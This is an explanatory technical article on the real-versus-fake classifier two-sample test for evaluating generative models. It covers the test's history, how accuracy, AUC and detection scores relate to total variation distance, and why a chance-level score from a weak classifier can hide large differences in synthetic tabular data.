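# Chance-level classifier accuracy as a score for generative models: the real-versus-fake test and its weaknesses

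## What the real-versus-fake test is and where it came from

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as faces, sentences, or rows of a table, and produces new ones of the same kind. The real examples come from an unknown probability distribution, and the model (the *generator*) is good to the extent that its own distribution matches that one. The real-versus-fake test measures this match indirectly. An evaluator mixes generated samples with real ones, trains a new classifier to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on samples held out from training. Evaluators take accuracy near 50% as a sign of realism. Researchers call the procedure the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST.

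An evaluator can check a program that diagnoses X-rays against the correct diagnoses, but a program that draws faces has no single correct output. Many different faces would be acceptable, though a copy of one from the training set would not. The natural substitute is the likelihood, the probability that the generator assigns to real examples it has not seen, but many models cannot provide it. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) lists generative adversarial networks, energy-based models and many scientific simulators among them. These models produce samples readily but offer no way to compute how probable a given sample was. The evaluator therefore has only generated and real samples to compare, which is why the test uses a classifier.

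The usual first step is to compare real and generated data one variable at a time. The review *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) describes the standard version, in which physicists sort the values into histogram bins and measure the mismatch between the bin counts. The result depends on the choice of bins and the number of samples, and single variables can match while their combinations are wrong. For example, a synthetic table can contain the right share of men and the right share of wives but list some of the men as wives. In *TabSCM*, a paper on a generator for tables, Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) checked for this fault in synthetic versions of a US census dataset. In the output of one rival generator, DCM, the entry "husband" or "wife" clashed with the recorded sex at a rate of 50.5%, against 0.07% in the real data. A classifier that takes in whole rows can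 detect such a clash even if no one thought to check for it.

### The procedure, with numbers

Suppose a hospital wants to publish synthetic patient records in place of its real ones. It trains a generator on all but 1,000 of its real records, which it sets aside as *reference data*. The generator produces 1,000 records. The evaluator labels the real records 0 and the generated ones 1, shuffles all 2,000 together, and splits them into a training set of 1,600 and a held-out set of 200 real and 200 generated records.

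Next the evaluator trains a classifier, such as a logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network, from scratch on the 1,600 labelled records. The trained classifier estimates the probability that a record came from the generator, and a record with an estimate above 0.5 is classified as generated. Finally the evaluator runs the classifier on the 400 held-out records and counts how many it classifies correctly. If it gets 118 of the 200 generated records and 110 of the 200 real ones right, that is 228 out of 400, an *accuracy* of 0.57.

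Only the held-out score is informative, because a flexible classifier can memorise 1,600 records along with their labels and score close to 100% on them even when both halves come from the same archive. The halves must also be equal in size for 0.5 to be the *chance level*, the score of a classifier that guesses. With nine real records for every generated one, a classifier that always answered "real" would score 0.9.

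A hypothesis test is used to judge whether an accuracy of 0.57 differs from 0.5 by more than luck. The *null hypothesis* is that real and generated records come from the same distribution, in which case no classifier can do better than chance on held-out records. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the paper that later users of the test generally cite, points out that the number of correct verdicts then follows a binomial distribution. For 400 records, that distribution has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 10. The probability of 228 or more correct verdicts, called the p-value, is about 0.003. An evaluator who had chosen the customary 5% significance level beforehand would reject the null hypothesis at about 217 or more correct verdicts, so this generator fails the test.

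Such a test can make two kinds of error. A type-I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions are identical, and the 5% level limits this to one case in twenty. A type-II error is accepting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. If the hospital's classifier had a true accuracy of only 0.52, a test on 400 held-out records would detect the difference about one time in five, a power of 0.2.

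Most researchers hope to reject the null hypothesis, but a generator's developer hopes to accept it, so a weak test works in the developer's favour. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the test's power, which rises with the size of the held-out set and with how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds chance.

### Accuracy, AUC and the detection score

Accuracy depends on the threshold that separates "real" from "generated". For example, a classifier might give three real held-out records scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and three generated ones scores of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, it calls all six records real and has an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing, even though it has learned to give generated records mostly higher scores.

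The *AUC* measures this as the probability that the classifier ranks a random generated sample as more fake than a random real one. The six records form nine pairs of one real and one generated record. The generated record ranks higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is again the chance level, and 1 means perfect separation. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real samples wrongly flagged as the line between real and fake moves.

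People who work on synthetic tables usually meet a third number. SDV's *Detection*, the documentation page for a set of metrics in the software library SDMetrics, describes a score that averages the AUC over several random splits and then rescales it:

detection score = 1 − (2 × max(AUC, 0.5) − 1)

A higher detection score is better, which reverses the direction of the AUC. An AUC of 0.5 gives the best possible score of 1, an AUC of 0.76 gives 0.48, and an AUC of 1 gives 0. For the hospital's generator, an AUC of 0.60 would be plausible given the accuracy of 0.57.

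| | Accuracy | AUC | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier guesses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hospital example | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Perfect separation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The name "C2ST" is easy to misread because it refers to two different scores. Lopez-Paz and Oquab gave the name to a test based on plain accuracy, but Jacob and colleagues use it for the rescaled AUC. A C2ST of 0.99 is therefore nearly perfect under Jacob and colleagues' definition and very poor under the original one. The library synthyverse reports the AUC without rescaling, so lower is better. The rescaling formula also varies slightly. Jacob and colleagues leave out the maximum, so an AUC of 0.48 would give a score of 1.04, whereas SDMetrics would cap it at 1.

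Converting the scores back to AUC often makes them easier to understand. On the census data, Jacob and colleagues report detection scores of 0.985 for the generator TabDiff, 0.869 for their own TabSCM and 0.112 for GOGGLE, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.51, 0.57 and 0.94. The classifier can barely distinguish TabDiff's rows from real ones, but it identifies GOGGLE's almost every time. SDV labels the metric as beta and warns that the score depends heavily on the underlying algorithm.

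### From Friedman to Lopez-Paz and Oquab

The idea reached print through particle physics. At a September 2003 conference of physicists and statisticians, the Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman presented *On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing*, which addresses how to compare two samples when each observation consists of many measurements. Good tests existed for a single measurement, but they lose power quickly as the number of measurements grows, because any finite sample is sparse in a space of many dimensions.

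Friedman used a classifier to reduce each observation to one number. His method pools the two samples, labels one +1 and the other −1, trains a classifier on them, and replaces each observation with its classifier score. Any existing one-dimensional test can then compare the two sets of scores. He lists the Mann–Whitney test as one option, and its statistic equals the AUC up to a scale factor, so the AUC version of the modern test is very nearly the same as his.

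Friedman also noted that the textbook tables for the one-dimensional test are valid only if the classifier is trained and scored on separate data. For cases where the same data are used for both, he proposed a permutation test, which involves shuffling the labels at random, retraining the classifier, and recomputing the statistic many times to see what values arise when the labels carry no information.

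He saw little value in the verdict alone. A hypothesis test reduces a dataset of perhaps millions of bits to one bit, accept or reject, and because two distributions are hardly ever exactly equal, enough data will nearly always lead to a rejection. He thought a rejection was useful as a reason to find out where the samples differ, and he recommended decision trees for this because their rules are readable.

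The proposal spread slowly. Thirteen years later, *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit* (2016) observed that most nuclear and particle physicists seemed unaware that classifiers could serve this purpose, though they routinely used them to separate signal from background. The same year, Lopez-Paz and Oquab, at Facebook's AI laboratory, called the strategy "relatively unexplored", though they listed earlier users, especially in neuroscience.

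Their version drops Friedman's second stage and uses the held-out accuracy itself as the statistic. They preferred it to the tests popular at the time, which compared samples through a kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two data points are. A neural network learns a representation from the samples, so the user doesn't have to choose one in advance, as a kernel test requires. An accuracy of 57% is also easier to interpret than the values kernel tests return. The number of correct classifications follows a binomial distribution under the null hypothesis, so the test needs no simulation. The classifier's confidence on individual samples also shows where the two distributions differ, which Friedman wanted to know too.

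They also checked the test on samples with known origins. When both samples came from the same normal distribution, the false rejection rate stayed within the 5% limit at every sample size from 25 to 10,000. They then used the test to distinguish machine-learning conference articles by topic, such as Bayesian inference from neuroscience, at a stricter 1% level. Using a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units, the test reached a power of 1.00 on all five pairs of topics, with between 138 and 394 held-out articles. The best competing test ranged from 0.95 to 1.00. This was a fairly easy trial because articles on different topics use different words, whereas a good generator differs from its reference data in much subtler ways.

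Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, give a further reason to expect the test to detect those subtler differences. Classifying is easier than generating and needs a simpler network, so a classifier can often pick up features that the generator missed. The evaluator can also give the classifier extra quantities as inputs, chosen because generators are known to get them wrong.

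### Why not use the discriminator that already exists?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a built-in classifier, called the discriminator, which trains in alternation with the generator. The discriminator learns to separate real samples from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the discriminator's training objective amounts to that of a real-versus-fake test. It would be convenient to use the discriminator's score at the end of training instead of running a separate test.

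They advise training a new classifier on real data that was not used to train the GAN and an equal number of new generated samples. The GAN's own discriminator may have over-fitted to particular artefacts that the generator produced during training, which would make it poor at detecting anything else. The generator has also been trained specifically to fool that discriminator. The discriminator's loss (the number its training tries to lower) depends on both networks, so a crude generator paired with a weak discriminator can have the same loss as a good generator paired with a strong one.

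Experiments support this, though indirectly. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) rates generators by matches against discriminators, and tested this on a toy problem where the generator's true quality was known. Once the generator became nearly perfect, its own discriminator no longer gave sensible ratings. A discriminator trained against ten past versions of its generator could still judge them, and its ratings fitted the true quality better. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) tried to improve GANs by removing harmful examples from the training data. Choosing the examples by their influence on the discriminator's loss did not improve the GANs' evaluation scores, apart from small gains in one setting. Choosing them by their influence on one standard image-quality score improved that score and another one.

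### The test in current use

Physicists eventually adopted the test too. In October 2026, Gassert, Magaña Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability*, presented a generator that imitates the mergers of black holes and other compact objects that the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors would pick up. Each merger has 13 parameters, including masses, spins and distance. They held back about 47,000 simulated detections, drew samples from the generator, and trained a neural network to tell the two apart. The network could not meaningfully do so, by AUC or by accuracy. They also ran two tests on single parameters and another on the full 13-dimensional space. Beforehand, they calculated how many samples they needed to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in one parameter with a power of 0.95, because too small a sample risks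 accepting a bad generator, which they call the more dangerous failure.

Papers on synthetic tables routinely use the test. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) computes the SDMetrics score with a logistic regression. *Privately Fine-Tuned LLMs Preserve Temporal Dynamics in Tabular Data* (2026) treats each table as a single sample. It uses a language-embedding model to turn each table into a vector, trains three classifiers on 70% of the vectors, and reports their AUC on the other 30%.

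The heaviest users of the test may be researchers in simulation-based inference, who can simulate an experiment but cannot write down its likelihood. They train a network to turn an observation into a posterior distribution, the spread of plausible parameter values. Benchmark problems have trusted samples from the correct posterior, which take the place of real data. *Spectra* (2026) compares 1,000 samples from each method with 1,000 reference samples, using a random forest and five-fold cross-validation. The forest trains on four fifths of the pooled data and is scored on the remaining fifth, rotating until every sample has been used for scoring. The comparison is repeated with five different draws of reference samples, and the final score is the average accuracy, ideally 0.5.

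*GenSBI* (2026), which presents software for the same field, goes further by taking a score near 0.5 to confirm that the samples are "statistically indistinguishable" from the reference, though it adds a separate check on whether the posterior's stated uncertainty is right. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) states the reverse implication, that if the two distributions are equal, even a perfectly trained classifier will score 50%. An imperfect classifier can score 50% even when the distributions differ, so Dax and colleagues count almost all the validation methods in their field as necessary but not sufficient conditions for accuracy.

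## What chance accuracy means for the best possible classifier

The classifiers described so far had to learn the difference between real and generated records from samples. A classifier that could instead use each record's exact probability in the real data and in the generator's output would be Bayes-optimal, meaning that no amount of training could improve it. Its accuracy is a simple measure of how far apart the real and generated distributions are.

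### Accuracy and total variation distance

Take a single column of the hospital's records, the type of admission, and suppose the generator gets the proportions slightly wrong.

| Admission | Real records | Generated records | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 50% | 60% | generated |
| Planned | 40% | 35% | real |
| Transfer | 10% | 5% | real |

The classifier receives one record, which is equally likely to be real or generated. Its accuracy is highest if it picks the source that produces that type of admission more often, so it labels emergencies as generated and all other admissions as real. It is then right about the 60% of generated records that are emergencies and the 50% of real records that are not, so its accuracy is 55%.

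The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. Here the set "emergency" has a probability of 0.5 in the real data and 0.6 in the generated data, and no other set has a larger gap, so TV is 0.1. The accuracy of 0.55 is one half plus half of 0.1, and the same relation holds for any two distributions:

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

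Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, give a short proof. They use the real-versus-fake test to check whether two sets of road tests of self-driving cars covered similar traffic, but the proof applies to any data. Every classifier, however complicated, divides the possible samples into a set A that it calls real and a remainder that it calls generated. Let P(A) be the probability that a real sample falls in A, and Q(A) the probability that a generated one does. The classifier is right about real samples with probability P(A) and about generated samples with probability 1 − Q(A). With equal numbers of each,

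accuracy = ½ [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best classifier is the one whose set A maximizes P(A) − Q(A), and the maximum is the total variation distance (TV) by definition.

Counting errors gives the same result. The best classifier is wrong only when the less likely source produced the record, so its errors come entirely from the overlap between the distributions. In the table the overlap is 50% + 35% + 5%, or 0.9, and the error rate is half of that, 0.45. In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the lowest possible error as 1/2 − TV/2 and use this identity to audit synthetic data.

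If the best possible classifier scores exactly 50%, the total variation distance (TV) is zero and the two distributions are identical. If it scores 100%, they don't overlap. In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) compute an "indistinguishability" score of 1 − 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|. For the best possible classifier, this equals 1 − TV, which is the overlap between the distributions. They warn that with an ordinary classifier, the score depends on the classifier's capacity and the form of its input data.

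### The output as a density ratio

Before the best classifier gives a verdict, it computes the probability that the record came from the generator. For a transfer patient this is 5 / (5 + 10), or one third. Call the output c. The *density ratio*, which is how many times likelier the record is under the real distribution than under the generator's, is then

density ratio = (1 − c) / c

The ratio is 2 for transfers, which are twice as common in the real data as in the generated data. It is 1.14 for planned admissions and 0.83 for emergencies. Many papers label the real samples 1 instead of 0, which changes the formula to c / (1 − c). The best classifier's output equals 0.5 for every possible record only when the two distributions match.

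The ratios contain much more information than the accuracy. If the evaluator counts each generated emergency as 0.83 of a record, each planned admission as 1.14 and each transfer as 2, the generated proportions become 50%, 40% and 10%, as in the real data. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* recommends this reweighting as a check on a trained classifier. If the reweighted samples still differ visibly from the real ones on some variable, the classifier has not learned the ratio. A match on each variable separately is weaker evidence that it has, because the combinations of variables may still be wrong. For a good generator, the ratios cluster tightly around 1, and a long tail of high values marks kinds of record that the generator produces too rarely.

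### How AUC relates to the same distance

The AUC scores a classifier on pairs of one real and one generated record. Bansal, Chen and Scott (2026) prove in *Conformal C2ST* that a classifier achieves the highest possible AUC by picking the record with the higher density ratio as the real one.

TV does not determine this best AUC exactly, but it confines it to a range:

1/2 + TV/2 ≤ best AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

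The lower limit comes from using only the best classifier's verdicts, not its probabilities. Many pairs then tie, and ties are broken at random. If a classifier flags a share t of the fakes and a share f of the real records, its verdicts alone have an AUC of 1/2 + (t − f)/2. For the best classifier, t − f equals TV, so this AUC is 1/2 + TV/2. Ranking records by the full density ratio gives an AUC at least as high.

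The upper limit on the AUC comes from the shape of the ROC curve. At any threshold, the share of fakes that are flagged can exceed the share of real records that are flagged by at most TV. The curve therefore never rises more than TV above the diagonal, and it cannot rise above 1, so the AUC is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) cites this limit as holding for any detector of AI-generated content. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), which concerns models that generate networks of nodes and links, uses the curve's height above the diagonal to estimate TV. It picks the threshold where that height is greatest on the training samples, and counts this choice as part of the training.

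The best AUC is at the bottom of its range when the density ratio takes only two values. It is at the top when a fraction TV of the generator's samples are impossible, the generator omits an equal fraction of the real ones, and it is otherwise perfect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the upper limit as the AUC of the best possible detector, which is correct only in this second case. For the admissions table, the range is 0.55 to 0.595 and the actual value is 0.5575.

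The detection score used for synthetic tables lies between (1 − TV)² and 1 − TV for the best classifier.

### Two normal distributions half a standard deviation apart

Suppose the records contain a single measurement, such as blood pressure, rescaled so that the real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generated values follow the same distribution, except that their mean is 0.5. Bansal and colleagues use this pair of distributions, with a second, uninformative measurement added, to introduce their test.

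The two bell curves cross at 0.25, halfway between the means. Values above 0.25 are more likely to be generated and values below it are more likely to be real, so the best classifier puts its boundary there. It classifies real and generated values correctly with the same probability, 0.599, so its accuracy is 0.599 and the TV is 0.197. The curves share about 80% of their area. A random generated value minus a random real one has mean 0.5 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability 0.638. This probability is the AUC, and it lies within the range possible for this TV, 0.599 to 0.678.

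Individual records remain hard to classify. A value of 2 is quite high, but its density ratio is 0.42, so even the best possible classifier assigns only a 71% probability that the generator produced it.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Best accuracy | TV | Best AUC | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.520 | 0.040 | 0.528 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.638 | 0.72 |
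| 1 | 0.691 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.683 | 0.921 | 0.16 |

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in a single normal variable raises the best possible accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.52. That was the smallest shift Gassert and colleagues wanted their black-hole test to detect. An accuracy of 0.6 already indicates a sizeable difference, although it sounds close to guessing. Lu and colleagues treat about 0.6 as the point where two sets of road tests differ so broadly that it is no longer worth searching for the particular situations responsible.

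### What an ordinary classifier's score can prove

A trained classifier also divides the possible samples into a set A and a remainder. Its set is one candidate among all those that the best classifier could have chosen, so P(A) − Q(A) cannot exceed TV. It follows that

TV ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

for any classifier whatever, as long as "accuracy" means its true accuracy and not the score on one small held-out set. The hospital's classifier scored 0.57 on 400 held-out records, which suggests a TV of at least 0.14. To allow for luck, Lu and colleagues subtract a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of held-out samples and δ the accepted risk of error. At a risk of 5%, the margin for 400 records is 0.061, which puts the true accuracy at 0.509 or more and TV at 0.018 or more. In their own tests they use a tighter interval, Wilson's, which for the hospital gives an accuracy of at least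 0.529 and a TV of at least 0.058.

Nothing in this calculation depends on the classifier being good. A clumsy classifier makes the bound lower than it could be, but never false.

A detection score also gives a lower bound on TV. No classifier has a higher AUC than the best one, so TV is at least 1 − √(detection score), apart from sampling error. On the census data, GOGGLE's score of 0.112 means that the distance between its distribution and the real one is at least 0.67. For TabSCM and TabDiff the bounds are only 0.07 and 0.01, and the true distances could be anywhere above those values.

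A score reliably above chance proves that the distributions differ, but a score at chance does not by itself prove that they match. In the example with a pair of normal distributions, Bansal and colleagues rotate the best boundary until it depends only on the second, uninformative measurement. The resulting classifier scores exactly 50%, although the best possible accuracy is 59.9%. A trained network can also miss a difference in more ordinary circumstances. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to data from a mixture of several and calculated that the best possible accuracy was 65%, but a neural network trained on too few samples scored about 50%, as did one with too few hidden units.

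Garland (2026) states in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier's failure to beat 50% is evidence that TV is small only if there is reason to think the classifier is nearly the best possible. Tao and colleagues are less strict and are willing to regard the synthetic data as similar to the real data if none of the classifiers an evaluator tries gives a large lower bound on TV. That seems reasonable as a working judgement after several strong and varied classifiers have failed. Tao and colleagues also show that the estimate falls below TV by twice the classifier's shortfall in accuracy. For example, a classifier that scores 0.51 where 0.60 was possible gives an estimate of 0.02 when TV is 0.20.

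Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that, for continuous data, no procedure can supply the missing upper bound without further assumptions. Any method that guarantees a valid 95% upper limit on TV for all distributions must return the trivial limit of 1 at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical, the data are one-dimensional and the samples are very large.

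A finite sample can hide a total difference between the real and generated distributions. Suppose a generator stores a billion billion values drawn from a continuous real distribution and outputs one of them at random. The real distribution gives any fixed list of values a probability of zero, so a classifier with access to the list would be right every time, and the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 1. But a thousand outputs of this generator would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look exactly like a thousand real values.

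An evaluator can get around the theorem by settling for a weaker kind of sameness. TV is the largest gap over all possible yes-or-no tests of a sample. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the evaluator restricts the tests to a class of limited flexibility, the largest gap over that class is a smaller distance that can be estimated to any desired precision from finite samples. Networks of a given size form such a class. If training finds the best of them and it scores at chance, the evaluator may conclude that no network of that size can tell the samples apart, which is useful to know but weaker than sameness. Hore and Barber instead add the same random noise to both samples and construct valid upper and lower limits for the distance between the blurred versions. A little noise hides only very fine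 differences, and more noise hides larger ones too.

### Two cases that strain the measure

Suppose 2% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis and the generator never produces a dialysis patient, a fault called *mode dropping*, but its records are otherwise perfect. The best classifier labels every dialysis patient real. It labels everyone else generated, because the generator produces the other patients slightly too often to make up for the missing 2%. It therefore classifies all the generated records and 2% of the real ones correctly, for an accuracy of 51%.

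The AUC is also 0.51, and the detection score is 0.98. On the hospital's held-out set, this classifier would get 204 of 400 verdicts right on average, short of the 217 needed to reject the null hypothesis. Reliably detecting such a small excess takes far more records. Yet the synthetic data are worthless for studying kidney failure. A generator that covers every patient group but produces gibberish 2% of the time would also score 51%, because TV measures how often the distributions disagree, regardless of how much the disagreement matters.

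The opposite problem arises with a generator whose photographs look flawless but always have even brightness values at the same 64 pixels. Brightness runs from 0 to 255 in whole steps, and nobody can see a change of one step. In a real photograph those 64 values are even or odd more or less at random, so all of them are even about once in 18 billion billion images. A classifier that checks those pixels scores 100%, and TV is 1 for all practical purposes. By this measure the generator is as bad as one that outputs blank images.

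Invisible differences can also arise without a deliberate mark. Bischoff and colleagues shifted a normal distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension, so each variable still looks well matched. The best possible accuracy is 0.55 with one dimension and, if the dimensions are independent, rises to 0.60 with four, 0.89 with 100 and 0.99 with 400. They also fitted two crude models, a single normal distribution and a mixture of 20, to images of the handwritten digit 1. The mixture's samples looked better, but a neural network separated each model's samples from the real digits with an accuracy of 1.0, so the score did not reflect the improvement.

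### From chance accuracy to realism

Evaluators often move straight from "the classifier scored about 50%" to "the generated data are realistic". Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The classifier is close to the best possible one for these two distributions.
2. There are enough data, both for the classifier to learn the differences and for the held-out score to reveal a small excess over chance.
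3. The split and the reference data are fair. The held-out samples are independent of the training samples, and the reference data represent the population that the generator is supposed to imitate.
4. Sameness of distribution is what we want from realism.

The premises about the classifier and the data together imply that the TV between the two sampled distributions is small. If the split and the reference data are fair, these are the distributions the evaluator meant to compare. Inferring realism from a small TV depends entirely on the last premise.

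Showing that a generative model fails the test requires much less than showing that it passes. A score well above chance means that the real and generated samples differ, even if the classifier is weak. Too little data makes such a score harder to get but does not undermine it. Both samples still need the same preparation, because the classifier will also detect differences introduced there, such as different file formats.

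An evaluator who reports a pass needs separate evidence that the classifier is close to the best possible, for example a check that it can find a small difference planted on purpose.

The test assumes that we want generated data to be the same as real data, and a better classifier or better data cannot fix that assumption. The hospital dataset that omits dialysis patients can score almost perfectly and still be useless. Photographs with only even-valued pixels can get the worst possible score even though they look fine to everyone. Simionescu and Costa found a related problem when they replaced a growing share of generated samples with copies of the training data. The generated samples mixed more closely with the real ones, but adding them to another model's training set helped less.

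## How the score depends on the classifier

Inferring realism from a chance-level score assumes that the classifier is close to the best possible one. A constructed example shows how completely this assumption can fail. Suppose each record is a point (x, y) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The real points evenly fill the top-right and bottom-left quadrants, where x and y have the same sign, and the generated points fill the other two. The two sets do not overlap, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1. A rule that calls a point real when xy is positive is always right.

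Each column is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both sets, so comparing the columns one at a time shows no difference. Scoring the points with a weighted sum of the columns, such as 3x + y, doesn't separate the sets either. In each set, every point has an equally likely counterpart on the opposite side of the centre with the opposite score, so both sets of scores are symmetric about zero. A random generated point therefore outscores a random real one half the time, whatever the weights. The AUC is exactly 0.5, and the detection score is 1, the best possible.

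Many published detection scores come from a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a record's columns and converts it into a probability. Training looks for the weights with the lowest loss. With equal numbers of real and generated records, the slope of the loss at zero weights, in the direction of any one column's weight, is proportional to the difference between that column's real and generated averages. If all the averages match, every slope is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best the model can do, and it gives every record a probability of 0.5. Categories enter as columns of zeros and ones, whose averages are the category frequencies. In effect, a logistic regression on the raw columns tests whether the averages match. A generator can get a column's spread or spikes wrong, or every relationship between columns, and still score at chance.

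This can happen with ordinary columns too. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are women on the gynaecology ward and half are men on the urology ward, and the generator swaps the wards. A logistic regression scores at chance on this table, although every generated record has the wrong ward for the patient's sex. Jacob and colleagues counted a milder fault of the same kind, records in which "husband" or "wife" clashes with the recorded sex.

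### Stronger classifiers on real tables

Classifiers built from decision trees do not have this limitation. A tree splits the records by one column after another, so the effect of a later column can depend on an earlier one. A random forest averages many trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the combined errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a widely used implementation of gradient boosting.

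In *Tabular Data Generation* (2022), Zein and Urvoy compared four classifiers on the output of three generators that were then standard: CTGAN, TVAE and Gaussian copulas. They trained each generator on 70% of a table and mixed its output with an equal number of the remaining real rows. Then they trained gradient boosting, a random forest, a neural network with 100 hidden units and XGBoost to tell the real rows from the generated ones, all with default settings and three-fold cross-validation. On each of the eight real tables, every classifier had an AUC above 0.80, and XGBoost's was above 0.92.

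The columns that let the classifier identify generated rows were mostly numerical. In the Adult table, an extract from the US census, the capital gains column has an isolated spike that stands for "more than 100000", and weekly working hours cluster at the standard contract lengths. Generators tend to smooth such spikes into humps, which a decision tree can isolate with a couple of splits.

Zein and Urvoy used this diagnosis to re-encode the numerical columns before training. In their best encoding, each value becomes its position in the column's sorted order, with tied values spread out evenly, and the generator learns which interval the position falls in and where in that interval it lies. For CTGAN on the Adult table, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.76. But on a table of credit data, the new encodings made CTGAN's output easier to detect, raising the AUC from 0.85 to between 0.88 and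 0.94. Even an AUC of 0.76 is far from a pass, since it implies a TV of at least 0.31.

Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025), in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, repeated the comparison with newer generators. They ran six generators five times on each of eleven tables and tried three classifiers: a logistic regression, a random forest, and an XGBoost model whose tree depth, learning rate and other settings they tuned by automatic search. XGBoost was consistently the strongest.

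They examined one generator, TabSyn, more closely and found an error that the weaker classifiers can miss. TabSyn is a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The Adult table codes schooling as a whole number, but TabSyn also produced values in between. XGBoost's estimated probability that a record was real dipped at those values.

One generated record described a 17-year-old woman who had left school by the eighth grade. XGBoost gave the record a probability of 0.036 of being real. In the real table, only 0.7% of 17-year-olds have that level of schooling, and people with that level are 49 years old on average. Kapar and colleagues split the prediction among the columns and found that her schooling alone made the record look slightly more real, but its combination with her age made the record look fake. The correlation between schooling and age is only 0.03 across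 the whole table but 0.54 among people aged 20 or under. A logistic regression has a single weight per column for the entire table, so it cannot use a relationship that holds only among the young.

### The same generators under two classifiers

Papers published in 2026 still use different classifiers. *Beyond Distribution Matching* reports logistic-regression detection scores between 0.946 and 0.979 for its own generator on six tables, and takes them as a sign that the samples are "highly realistic". *XGenBoost* (Achterberg, Haas and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the AUC of an XGBoost classifier, which is tuned in 32 trials on a validation set and then scored on real rows from a separate test set and an equal number of new synthetic rows.

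Several generators appear in both papers but were trained separately for each, so a difference in scores could come from differences between the trained copies. Both papers also report a Shape score, which measures how closely each column's distribution matches the real one, averaged over columns. Where the Shape scores agree, the copies are probably of similar quality. The table below gives the logistic-regression result as published and converted to an AUC.

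| Generator and table | Shape in the two papers | Logistic regression: detection score | Logistic regression: AUC | Tuned XGBoost: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM, Adult | 98.9%, 98.7% | 0.960 | 0.52 | 0.619 |
| TabDDPM, Default | 98.4%, 98.3% | 0.981 | 0.51 | 0.915 |
| TabSyn, News | 96.5%, 97.7% | 0.839 | 0.58 | 0.987 |
| CTGAN, Adult | 83.8%, 84.2% | 0.644 | 0.68 | 0.998 |
| TabSyn, Adult | 95.1%, 99.0% | 0.572 | 0.71 | 0.668 |

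On Default, a table of credit-card customers, the diffusion model TabDDPM has a nearly perfect detection score of 0.98 by one measure. Its XGBoost result, converted to the same kind of score, would be 0.17, which means its data is easy to recognise as synthetic. TabSyn shows a similar contrast on News, a table about online articles.

On the Adult table, however, a logistic regression separated TabSyn's rows from real ones better than the tuned XGBoost did. A stronger classifier should not do worse on the same rows, so the two classifiers were probably given different synthetic rows. The differences in Shape scores (95.1% against 99.0%) and in scores for pairs of columns (86.7% against 97.7%) support this. Since a logistic regression responds only to mismatched averages, an AUC of 0.71 means that the copy of TabSyn in *Beyond Distribution Matching* got some column averages or category frequencies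 wrong. Neither paper gives a reason. Achterberg and colleagues used the official code with its default settings, and the most likely explanation is that the copy in *Beyond Distribution Matching* was less well trained. A published detection score therefore depends on the training run as well as the classifier.

The two papers also prepared the data differently. Achterberg and colleagues round every generated number to the precision of the original table, which removes the fractional schooling codes that Kapar and colleagues found. In *Beyond Distribution Matching*, sample rows from the generator TabDiff include a capital gain of 8010.6533, although the real values are whole dollars. A logistic regression treats that value almost like 8011, but a classifier with enough trees may detect the decimals.

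The best argument for a weaker classifier is that a strong one can reach an AUC near 1 because of faults that no user would care about. Kapar and colleagues give differences in numerical precision as an example. A strong classifier can also fail to rank generators. On the News table, four of the seven methods that Achterberg and colleagues compared had an XGBoost AUC of 1.000. A logistic regression still gives such methods different scores.

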